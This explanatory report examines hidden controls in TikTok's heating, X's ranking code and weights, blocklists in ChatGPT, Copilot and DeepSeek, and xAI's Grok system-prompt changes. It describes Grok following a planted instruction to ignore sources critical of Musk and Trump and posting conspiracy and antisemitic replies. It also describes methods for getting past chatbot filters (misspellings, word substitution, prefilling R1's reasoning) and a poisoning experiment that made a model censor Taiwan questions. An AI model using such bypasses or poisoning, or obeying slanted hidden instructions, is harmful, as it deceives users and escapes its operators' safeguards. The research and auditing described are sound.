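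Heating differs from a fixed multiplier because an employee chooses how many views a video should get and leaves the software to reach that number. An auditor could therefore read every weight in the ranking formula and find nothing unusual. The evidence would be in the records of who heated which video, for how many views and why.

TikTok used heating partly for commercial reasons, offering to promote influencers' and brands' videos in exchange for partnerships. Forbes also found that employees had broken the company's rules by heating their own accounts and those of people they knew personally. One incident brought an account more than three million views.

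According to the internal documents, heated videos accounted for about 1–2% of daily views. TikTok told the research firm eMarketer that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in For You feeds (eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023)). The two figures seem to conflict, but the first is a share of views and the second a share of videos. If both are right and cover the same places and period, the average heated video got

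1% ÷ 0.002% = 500

times as many views as the average video, or 1,000 times at the upper figure of 2%. That is quite possible on an app where most videos find few viewers. TikTok's much smaller number therefore doesn't refute the documents, and it says little about how much of people's viewing staff had chosen by hand.

The statement about who could approve videos also didn't explain the purpose of each boost. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating "would be a first step". eMarketer suggested labelling heated videos, as apps already label sponsored ones. A label would show viewers that somebody at the company had promoted the video, but not whether the reason was a brand deal or an employee's friendship.

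### What X published in 2026

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that determined which posts and advertisements X recommended, and to do so again every four weeks, PPC Land reported. X released the code on January 20. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the release apparently lacked the ranking weights, and that X had not published the final model or information about its training data. Without the weights, readers could see that X counted replies and likes, but not which mattered more.

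X updated the code in May, and X (2026) wrote in the accompanying notes: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." In machine learning, a feature is an input to a model, so X is claiming that its new ranking model, Phoenix, learns what is relevant from users' past behaviour instead of from signals that engineers designed. The claim doesn't cover what happens to the model's predictions afterwards. The same notes describe a weighted sum, a rule that lowers the scores of repeated authors, an adjustment for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and a dozen filters.

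*The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by the developer Aras, reports that when a request to the feed names a particular "push-to-home" post, the software puts that post at the top without needing a score for it. Aras also found that the public code lacked a helper module that 16 files relied on, so a central part of the system would not compile. Also missing were the instructions for Grok, the language model that X uses to judge the quality and category of posts.

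Slashdot reported that the August 13 release made the codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger. The release also included the weights, and Antipov (2026) listed the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or private message | 5 |
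| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of likes and reports. Some readers missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X's developers added a correction the next day. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012, or about half as much.

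The published weights also show how decisions about what kind of conversation to reward have changed. In 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to figures that Messing found and Bekavac and Mayer repeat. By August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much as a like.

Several hand-written multipliers then adjust the score. One multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. Another shrinks with each additional post by the same author, down to 0.25. Musk's account reportedly bypassed this kind of limit in 2023. A separate rule lifts posts by authors with few followers towards roughly the 15th or 16th place in the feed, if the post is less than a day old and has few views. Such boosts can be useful because a model that learns from past reactions has little data on newcomers, and somebody has to decide whether to give them a chance.

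Antipov also describes the visibility filters, which can keep posts with certain labels, such as some kinds of spam or sexual content, out of strangers' recommendations while still showing them to the author's followers. One label, "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY", hides a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. It is unclear from the name what counts as an emergency or who can declare one.

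X supplied the code that trains and serves Phoenix, along with synthetic data and scaled-down settings, so that others can run the system and study the method. They cannot use these to reproduce the live model's predictions about a real user, because those predictions depend on what the model learned from X's own data. Some of the settings also vary between groups of users in experiments, so a published value may not apply to everyone.

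Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in January that the new design made bias harder to find. In Wiedemann's view, X no longer needs to write a preference for right-wing content into its code, because a model trained on reactions learns that anger keeps people on the platform. This is a reasonable warning about trained models, and the later publication of the weights doesn't resolve it. Wiedemann also said that earlier code had directly shown a preference for Musk's posts. The 2023 labels alone don't establish this, since Twitter said they measured reach and did not change it.

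### Whether the published code is the code in use

Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the ranking code before its August release (Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*), but early access alone does not confirm that the code matched what X's servers were running.

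In the most thorough outside examination so far, Bekavac and Mayer studied X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to its source. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had not published. All 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and the real values were set outside the code. With those defaults every post would score zero, so the published file did not describe the live feed. They also found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 feed no longer used, which a less careful reader could have mistaken for current rules.

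The 2025 code also contained a successor to the old political labels. Grok could mark a post as left, right or neutral, and according to a comment in the code, the label was used only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that used the label, but they could not check what X's unpublished services did with it.

The August 2026 release fills some of these gaps, most importantly the missing weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that it matches the live system. Even confirming that the code matches would not be enough, because a company can run the published program with a different number in its settings. Reviewers would need to see the values in force at a given time, any exceptions for particular accounts, and a history of changes to both.

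X is also testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts over the past month. Users can't use it to find out whether X boosted somebody else's posts.

### Looking for a boost from outside

Researchers without access to the settings have used public engagement figures to look for boosts. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024), Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared Musk's account with those of other prominent users and searched for a date when engagement changed abruptly. They found one around July 13, 2024, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. After that date, views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238%, a larger rise than for the comparison accounts.

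The comparison group helps to rule out changes that affected everyone on X equally, but not a sudden rise in interest in Musk. July 13 was also the day a gunman tried to assassinate Trump, and Musk's endorsement made him a central figure in the election. In the formula, a boost raises m and real interest raises the values of p. Either can produce the same score, and outsiders see only the views and reactions that follow. In the earlier example, post B could reach 0.60 because an engineer set m to 4 or because its readers became four times as likely to like it and to reply to it.

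Reposts rose faster than views, so reposts per view increased by roughly 40%, which is weak evidence about the cause. If X had simply shown Musk's posts to more people who didn't care about them, reposts per view should have fallen. The increase therefore fits a rise in interest at least as well as a boost, though X could have boosted the posts mainly among Musk's supporters.

In a second comparison, Graham and Andrejevic found that Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, without a matching gain in likes or reposts. This pattern looks more like a change in ranking, but curious or hostile readers could also have viewed the posts without liking them, and the view counts came from X itself.

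Two later studies, both cited by Bekavac and Mayer, used stronger designs to answer a broader question, but neither tested for a boost to Musk's account. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) audited X with artificial accounts during the 2024 election and found that the default timelines of new accounts leaned right. A new account has no history, so its owner's past interests can't explain the lean, although the popularity of the posts among other users still might. Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment and found that engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the ranking caused the difference. But the experiment tested the ranking as a whole, so it can't separate the trained model's predictions from the weights and multipliers that X's staff applied to them.

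## Blocklists in ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and DeepSeek

Few users notice when a ranking weight moves a post up or down, but a blocklist is easier to notice because it removes an answer altogether. In late 2024, ChatGPT ended conversations when the name "David Mayer" came up. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, came with a coded list of 1,170 forbidden words. The Chinese company DeepSeek filters its chatbot to comply with censorship rules, but it lets anyone download its models, so outsiders can run them without the filters.

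### How a blocklist works

The simplest blocklist uses string matching. The software compares the user's message or the model's answer with each entry on the list and acts if it finds a match. It doesn't take meaning into account, so it misses misspelled names and acts on mentions of innocent people who share a listed name. Some companies store hashes instead of words. A hash function turns a text into a short number, which is always the same for that text, and it is hard to recover the text from the number. The software hashes each word and checks whether the number is on the list.

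Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots to see where blocks occurred. An input block stops a request before the model writes anything. When the chatbot searches the web, a block can also come after the search but before the answer. An output block comes once the model has started writing. Because chatbots send answers in small pieces, a filter may find a forbidden word only when most of the text is already on the screen. The service then cuts the answer off and replaces it with an error message. When asked "Who is the leader of China?" in one test, Alibaba's Qwen service sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up showing only a warning about inappropriate content.

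### Telling a block from a learned refusal

A filter leaves different traces from a refusal the model has learned. The model generates a learned refusal as its answer, and the software delivers it like any other text.

| Test | Filter outside the model | Refusal learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Read the network traffic | An error code, such as "content_filter" | The code for a normal ending |
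| Watch the screen | Often an error, a pop-up or text that vanishes | An ordinary sentence |
| Misspell or encode the sensitive word | Often gets an answer | Less likely to help, since the model can still grasp the meaning |
| Run the same weights elsewhere | The block disappears | The refusal remains |

Repeating a question is of limited help in telling a blocklist from a learned refusal. Ablove and colleagues asked each question five times, and in four of the services input blocks recurred every time. But of the 349 queries that triggered an output block at least once, only 29 did so in all five attempts, because the filter acts on the model's output, which varies each time. Learned refusals were similarly inconsistent, appearing in about three attempts out of five.

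How a refusal looks on screen can also be misleading about its source. DeepSeek blocked inputs without a warning or pop-up, so the researchers needed the network traffic to distinguish these blocks from learned refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates hard censorship, an open refusal or a placeholder, from soft censorship, the silent omission of a viewpoint. Because these categories describe what the user receives, they don't show whether an open refusal came from a filter or from training.

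### The names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In December 2024, Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that asking ChatGPT to write "David Mayer" produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response". The user then had to open a new chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt.

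Users soon worked out much of the mechanism. Some suspected a glitch token, a piece of text that a model handles badly because it was rare in its training data. In the discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting "David Mayer"?*, one person objected that glitch tokens had not caused this error before and that the name was common online. Another theory involved Akhmed Chatayev, a terrorist who had used the name as an alias. ChatGPT could write about Chatayev, but an answer about his aliases broke off partway.

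A user in the OpenAI forum thread *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* found that ChatGPT could interpret the name when it was written in base64, a code that turns text into other letters and digits. But 404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error. Both results are consistent with a filter that checks the text of ChatGPT's answers. The model can interpret an encoded name without writing it out, but it has to write the blocked name when it reverses the letters.

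OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer's name and said its system had flagged the name by mistake. According to Particle.news' *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist*, five other names still caused errors: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI's statement implies that the company had a tool for flagging names, but it doesn't explain the other five errors.

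Defamation is the most likely reason for at least one entry in ChatGPT's blocklist. Hood, an Australian mayor, had accused ChatGPT of defaming him. In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and said it was meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing facts about people. The article's author thought Edwards was speculating like everyone else. Still, a filter is an obvious response to such a complaint, because OpenAI can't guarantee that retraining will stop a model from repeating a falsehood, while adding a name to a blocklist blocks every sentence that contains it, including true ones.

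Privacy law may explain another entry. ZME Science noted that Scorza had filed a request under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. But many other people have presumably made such requests without being added to the list.

The block also affected people who had never complained. Many people are called David Mayer, and while the block lasted, any of them could have ended a chat by pasting in their CV. Pranksters could also exploit it. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user who hadn't spotted the name would not have known why.

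### Copilot's hashed word list

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of hashes in GitHub Copilot and recovered most of the hashed words. According to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, the software checked what programmers typed and what Copilot suggested against the list. The list contained offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

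Hashing is a poor way to hide a blocklist because most of its entries are words that people already know. Although hashes are hard to reverse, anyone who has the list and the hash function can hash every word in a dictionary and keep the ones that match. A laptop can try millions of words in seconds. Hashing does protect a long random password, because nobody can guess it.

Some matches may be accidental, because different texts can have the same hash. A 32-bit hash, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values. With 1,170 of them on a list, the chance that an unrelated phrase matches an entry is

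1,170 ÷ 4,300,000,000 ≈ 1 in 3.7 million.

Someone who tried 100 million phrases would therefore expect about 27 false matches. A match with a well-known slur is good evidence that the slur is on the list, but a match with an odd string of letters may be chance.

Hashing Copilot's blocklist kept its slurs out of plain sight, which is a reasonable aim. But because the list shipped with the product, an outsider could recover most of it and criticize the political entries. According to the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT's filter acted on the answer before returning it to the user. Users learned which names were blocked only by triggering the filter.

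Most programmers who ran into such a block would not have looked for hashes. Users in the GitHub thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* treated it as a bug. One, who worked in fashion, pointed out that age and gender were ordinary categories in the industry's data. Another suggested putting "x_" in front of the blocked word, which can defeat a string match.

### DeepSeek's filters

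Chinese companies have a legal reason to use blocklists. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that they must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords. To get approval for a public service, they must also submit a test set of 2,000 questions. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A company can meet these demands by filtering, training or both.

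DeepSeek does both, and researchers have examined its models through several routes.

| Route | Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web chat, March 2025 | V3 | 80 questions in English and in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, five times each | Filters blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once |
| DeepSeek's API, February–March 2025 | R1 | 646 topics censored in China, nearly all in Chinese | 4 rejected, 8 blank replies, 72 answers that dropped the topic |
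| Downloaded weights, 2025 | R1 | 30 English questions on each of 96 topics | Every answer censored for 66 topics |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud, 2025 | V3 | 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored | 13.4% censored |

Subtracting one row from another would not give the filter's effect, because the questions, models and languages differ. The rows are still informative because each study also recorded how the answers failed.

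In the web chat, Ablove and colleagues counted 230 blocks in 1,200 attempts, or about 19%. Output blocks made up 62% of them. Every query that the input filter stopped contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. The researchers got past the input filter with misspellings in English and similar-sounding characters in Chinese. They got past the output filter by asking the model to replace the sensitive words with others. These tricks eventually worked for every blocked query, so the trained models could produce relevant answers that the services were withholding.

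The API seems to have filtered much less. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, got the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of their 646 prompts. Even if a filter also caused the eight blank replies, it stopped less than 2% of the prompts. In 72 cases, R1 wrote about the topic in its visible reasoning and then gave an answer containing none of the prompt's key terms. Training is the more likely cause of these omissions, although API users can't rule out a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer.

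### What remains in the downloaded weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran R1 themselves, so DeepSeek's filters could not have affected its answers. R1 normally reasons before it answers, but on sensitive questions it left the reasoning empty and gave a stock text praising China or, less often, a refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Ablove and colleagues received the same refusal, word for word, 36 times from DeepSeek's web chat. The network traffic marked those replies as normal answers, and the fact that R1 gives the same refusal without DeepSeek's filters is further evidence that it came from training.

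Testers came closest to putting the same question to both the filter and the model when they asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When Ablove and colleagues asked in Chinese, the web chat's input filter stopped the question every time. TechCrunch asked a copy of R1 hosted by another company, Groq, which also refused, according to Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*. Removing the filter therefore doesn't get the user an answer on this subject. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found a similar result in 2024, when it compared Chinese companies' own sites with copies of their models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. DeepSeek's model followed the party line on both.

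Learned censorship can be removed too, but it takes more than deleting a list. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and got full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored, so the knowledge was still in the weights. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored topics, and its version censored none of the same prompts. But when GPT-4.1 compared the two sets of answers, it rated those obtained from the original R1 with the added words as more factual 58% of the time.

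The figure for V3 on Azure is low partly because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, which makes almost any other model look freer by comparison. On the same prompts, six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored 0.3% or less. Very little of R1's censorship therefore passed to the smaller models, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this research as evidence that it did. DeepSeek could easily have passed the censorship on if it had wanted to. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

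### Later models

DeepSeek kept both layers after the first R1. In 2025 China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked the updated R1-0528 on DeepSeek's site about police in Jiangyou after protests there. The site started to display an answer and then removed it all, as an output filter would. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test. That score is based on the content of the answers, so it would not reflect a filter like the one in the Jiangyou case if CAISI tested the model without one.

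CEIAS tested DeepSeek V3.2 in April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The questions covered 37 countries and entities. On politically sensitive topics, about one answer in four switched to official Chinese messaging, even on subjects such as human rights in Estonia. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share was 35% in English and 75% in Mandarin. OpenRouter may send the same request to different hosts, some with their own system prompts, so CEIAS could not say whether the weights alone would produce the same answers.

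### Measuring the two layers separately

With open weights, an outsider can put the same questions to the company's app and to a private copy of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the private copy refuses 40 questions out of 100 and the app leaves 55 unanswered, including those 40. The filter then accounts for the other

55 − 40 = 15

lost answers. It may also block some of the 40 that the model would have refused anyway, so the filter itself could be stopping anywhere from 15 to 55 questions. Removing it would restore 15 answers, and the other 40 would require retraining or a trick like the one Naseh and colleagues used.

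Outsiders can usually measure only the overall rate at which a closed service fails to answer. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, counted blank replies and stated refusals together and found that DeepSeek failed to answer about 36% of 145 political questions in Chinese. This figure is a fair measure of what users get, but it doesn't show which layer is responsible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also notes that outside filters and learned behaviour are hard to tell apart in closed models.

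An API can't replace the downloaded weights in this comparison because it may have its own filters. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, some sensitive prompts returned HTTP 400 errors, a sign that a server had rejected them before the model ran. Even with open weights, the comparison works only if the app and the download use the same model version, system prompt and settings.

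## Grok's system prompt changes and xAI's decision to publish them

Unlike a blocklist, which stops an answer, a line in a system prompt can change what the answer says without any visible sign. The best-known examples come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok privately on its website or in an app, or tag @grok in a post on X and get a public reply. Three times in 2025, Grok's answers on political subjects changed abruptly, and each time xAI blamed instructions given to the model rather than the model itself. After the second incident, xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts.

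Much of what people shared about these instructions came from asking Grok. A language model can easily make up a plausible instruction, so screenshots of its answers are weak evidence unless xAI's staff or published files confirm the wording.

### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, and was soon using the prompt to patch its answers. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, the model put Donald Trump first. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added an instruction not to comment on such cases while staff looked for the cause.

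A more contentious instruction came to light that weekend. In a February 23 post reproduced by Latin Times (2025), X user Wyatt Walls quoted a line from the part of the prompt that handles search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Other users had asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and saw such an order mentioned in the model's visible reasoning. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports reproducing this once. Visible reasoning is also weak evidence, but xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin then confirmed the instruction on X.

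Nobody outside xAI knows exactly how long the line was live. Walls posted it six days after Grok 3's release, and TechCrunch found that Grok was mentioning Trump again by that Sunday morning. Babuschkin said xAI had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. Euronews (2025) later asked Grok the same question, and it answered "Elon Musk".

According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In a separate post, he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The Decoder also reports that xAI's review process missed the line before a larger update went live. Both accounts can be true only if somebody reviewed the larger update without noticing or questioning the line. Either way, one employee was able to put an instruction protecting the company's owner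 into a public product.

Babuschkin also argued that xAI deserved credit because users could see the prompt. But the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which he described as a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in conversations on other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how this happened to a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Another user had asked about a picture of a dog. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), New York Times reporter Aric Toler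 first documented the pattern, CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it, and X then appears to have deleted the replies.

xAI published a statement the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This is all that xAI revealed about the instruction. A longer version circulated in screenshots and news reports, but it came from Grok's own replies.

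The statement gave a start time for the edit but no end time. 404 Media reported that the episode lasted "a few hours". But on May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company attributed this answer to the same edit, but The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If the edit was the cause, it may have stayed in place longer than the replies about South Africa suggest.

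### What "unauthorized modification" leaves out

By May, xAI had a code review process for prompt changes. In code review, a second person normally reads and approves a change before it goes into the product. xAI said that somebody had "circumvented" this process but did not explain how. If the software accepted unreviewed changes, anyone with access to the prompt could have skipped the review. If the software normally refused them, the person needed special permissions, a false approval or another route into the system. Each of these faults needs a different fix, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the "additional checks and measures" xAI promised would work.

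Companies have a reason to let staff bypass review in an emergency. A full review could have delayed OpenAI's Sunday-night fix for ChatGPT's flattery. An emergency route is much safer if it automatically records who used it and alerts other staff. xAI did not say whether it had such a route.

xAI also did not name the person responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted, or indicate how senior that person was. "Unauthorized" means only that the edit lacked approval, so it could describe a new engineer, an executive or an intruder using somebody else's account. A company that keeps its prompts under version control can normally trace a change to an account within minutes. xAI said its investigation was thorough, so it probably knew more than it published. A company may have good reasons not to name an employee in public, but these don't explain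 why it withheld the text of the edit or the way the person got around the review.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. And, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again.

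### July 2025: old instructions return

Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The company also added a line to the published prompt telling the model not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared screenshots of the posts, and xAI removed the new line from GitHub that evening.

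xAI later attributed the behavior to a different set of instructions, in an account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Staff noticed the bad responses the next morning, removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and blamed three lines. These lines instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct"; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

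xAI found that mirroring a user's tone, which does little harm in a thread about baseball, made the bot reinforce hate speech in threads already full of it. The company disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, according to the copy of its statement in *Groks instructies*. That time agrees with xAI's figure of 16 hours live.

Removing one line at a time is a good way to find a cause, and xAI gave far more detail than it had in May. But xAI published none of the test results, and some observers doubted that a prompt could have so large an effect. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that nobody could push other companies' models into such behaviour with a small prompt change. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *No, Grok, No*, suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. There was some reason for this suspicion, since Musk had asked X users in June for "divisive facts" to train Grok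 on, and PolitiFact (2025) found numerous falsehoods among the replies.

But Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports, the private version of Grok had behaved normally. If both versions ran on the same trained model, the difference came from the prompt or from the posts the public bot was reading. Training may still have mattered, because it determines how far a model will follow an instruction to copy the tone of what it reads. A safer model given the same three lines might have stayed polite or refused.

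### How well the remedies worked

The July failure began with a code update that pulled in old instructions. Nobody needed to edit the current prompt, so a reviewer who checked only edits to prompt files might have seen nothing wrong. To catch such a fault, the reviewer would have to read the complete text the model receives after the software assembles it. xAI's July repairs came closer to this by deleting the old instructions and adding end-to-end tests, which examine the whole system's answers.

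xAI's own timeline shows that its monitoring failed. The round-the-clock team it had promised should have been most useful at night, but xAI said it first noticed the problem in the morning, and the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon. Either the team was not yet working, or it lacked the means or authority to stop the bot quickly. In February and May, too, users had raised the alarm publicly before xAI acknowledged anything.

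A year later, xAI (2026) published a new version of its risk framework that listed public comments on X, internal alerts and reports from employees among its ways of detecting incidents. Public comments can help detect mistakes in Grok's public replies, which thousands of people see. They would be much less useful for private chats, where a slanted answer may reach only one person who has nothing to compare it with. The framework also says that xAI "may" examine an incident after resolving it, so a public explanation like the one in July remains optional.

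### The published prompts, 2025–2026

xAI put its first prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after restoring the version from before the edit. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Anyone can see each published revision and what it added or removed, which is more useful than a single copy of the latest text.

By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4 on its website and on X, the reply bot, and the "Grok Explain" feature on X. It also included the text that xAI adds before API requests. This disclosure is unusual, and without it developers may assume that the API gives them the model without hidden instructions.

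The repository left out some of Grok's prompts. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* describes prompts that were exposed to anyone on Grok's website, including those for a romantic anime companion, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controlled the world. These personas were not among the products on the institute's list, and a user who read only the repository would have had little idea that xAI had written such instructions.

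In mid-July 2025, the repository served its purpose by letting readers see how xAI worded and then revised its fix for two problems with the new Grok 4. Users had found that the model sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI announced that it had changed the prompts, and Willison (2025) traced the announcement to specific revisions on GitHub. In one, xAI told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, a line the company later extended.

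A week earlier, the published history had misled people about the cause of Grok's antisemitic replies. In the posts collected in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison's best guess on July 10 was that two published lines, including the one on politically incorrect claims, had caused them. Two days later, xAI blamed the three old lines. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people who are politically correct was not in the published history. An incomplete log can mislead readers because they look for the cause among the changes they can see.

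xAI later published few changes to the prompts. A copy of its GitHub page from autumn 2025 lists the latest change as September 2, and a copy from September 2026 lists it as November 18, 2025. The prompts had gone almost ten months without a published change, although xAI had updated its feed code and its coding agent as recently as September 10, 2026. The company probably kept changing the prompts without publishing the changes, since it had revised them several times in July 2025 alone.

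The gap also makes test results harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the day before the last update, reports testing the model with its "production system prompt". Anyone repeating those tests in 2026 would need to know which text that was and whether users were still getting it. They could have checked both in the repository if xAI had kept it up to date.

No published change coincided with one later scandal. In January 2026, when Grok was being criticized for sexualized images of underage girls, reporters looked up its safety instructions on GitHub. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reports that xAI had last updated them two months before. The instructions banned help with requests that clearly aimed at sexual material involving children, but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women.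 Publication let outsiders criticize a specific sentence, but they couldn't tell whether that sentence had caused the images, whether xAI had since changed it, or whether the image generator followed different rules.

### Whether the published text is the text in use

Outsiders cannot confirm that xAI's servers use the published prompts. Willison noted in July 2025 that the company updated the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. This would keep xAI from forgetting to publish a change, but the company could still leave a product out of the system. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as templates, which software fills in and combines before the model receives them. An auditor would need the finished text for a particular request, including anything other code added.

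Asking Grok to repeat its prompt is a poor way to check whether xAI is using the published version. A long answer that matched the GitHub file word for word would suggest that the model had access to the text, but it could have found the file through a web search. Willison had this problem with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that seemed to refuse to show its prompt. The refusal might have been deliberate, or a fault in how the page displayed the text. When some prompt text appeared, it might have come from a search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove which prompt a server used, but xAI's repository doesn't include such proof.

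Even a complete and verified prompt would explain only some changes in behaviour. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, and that Grok 2 and Grok 3 kept giving a more cautious answer when reporters rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or a control elsewhere in the system, though different search results could also have contributed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for transparency about these other mechanisms.

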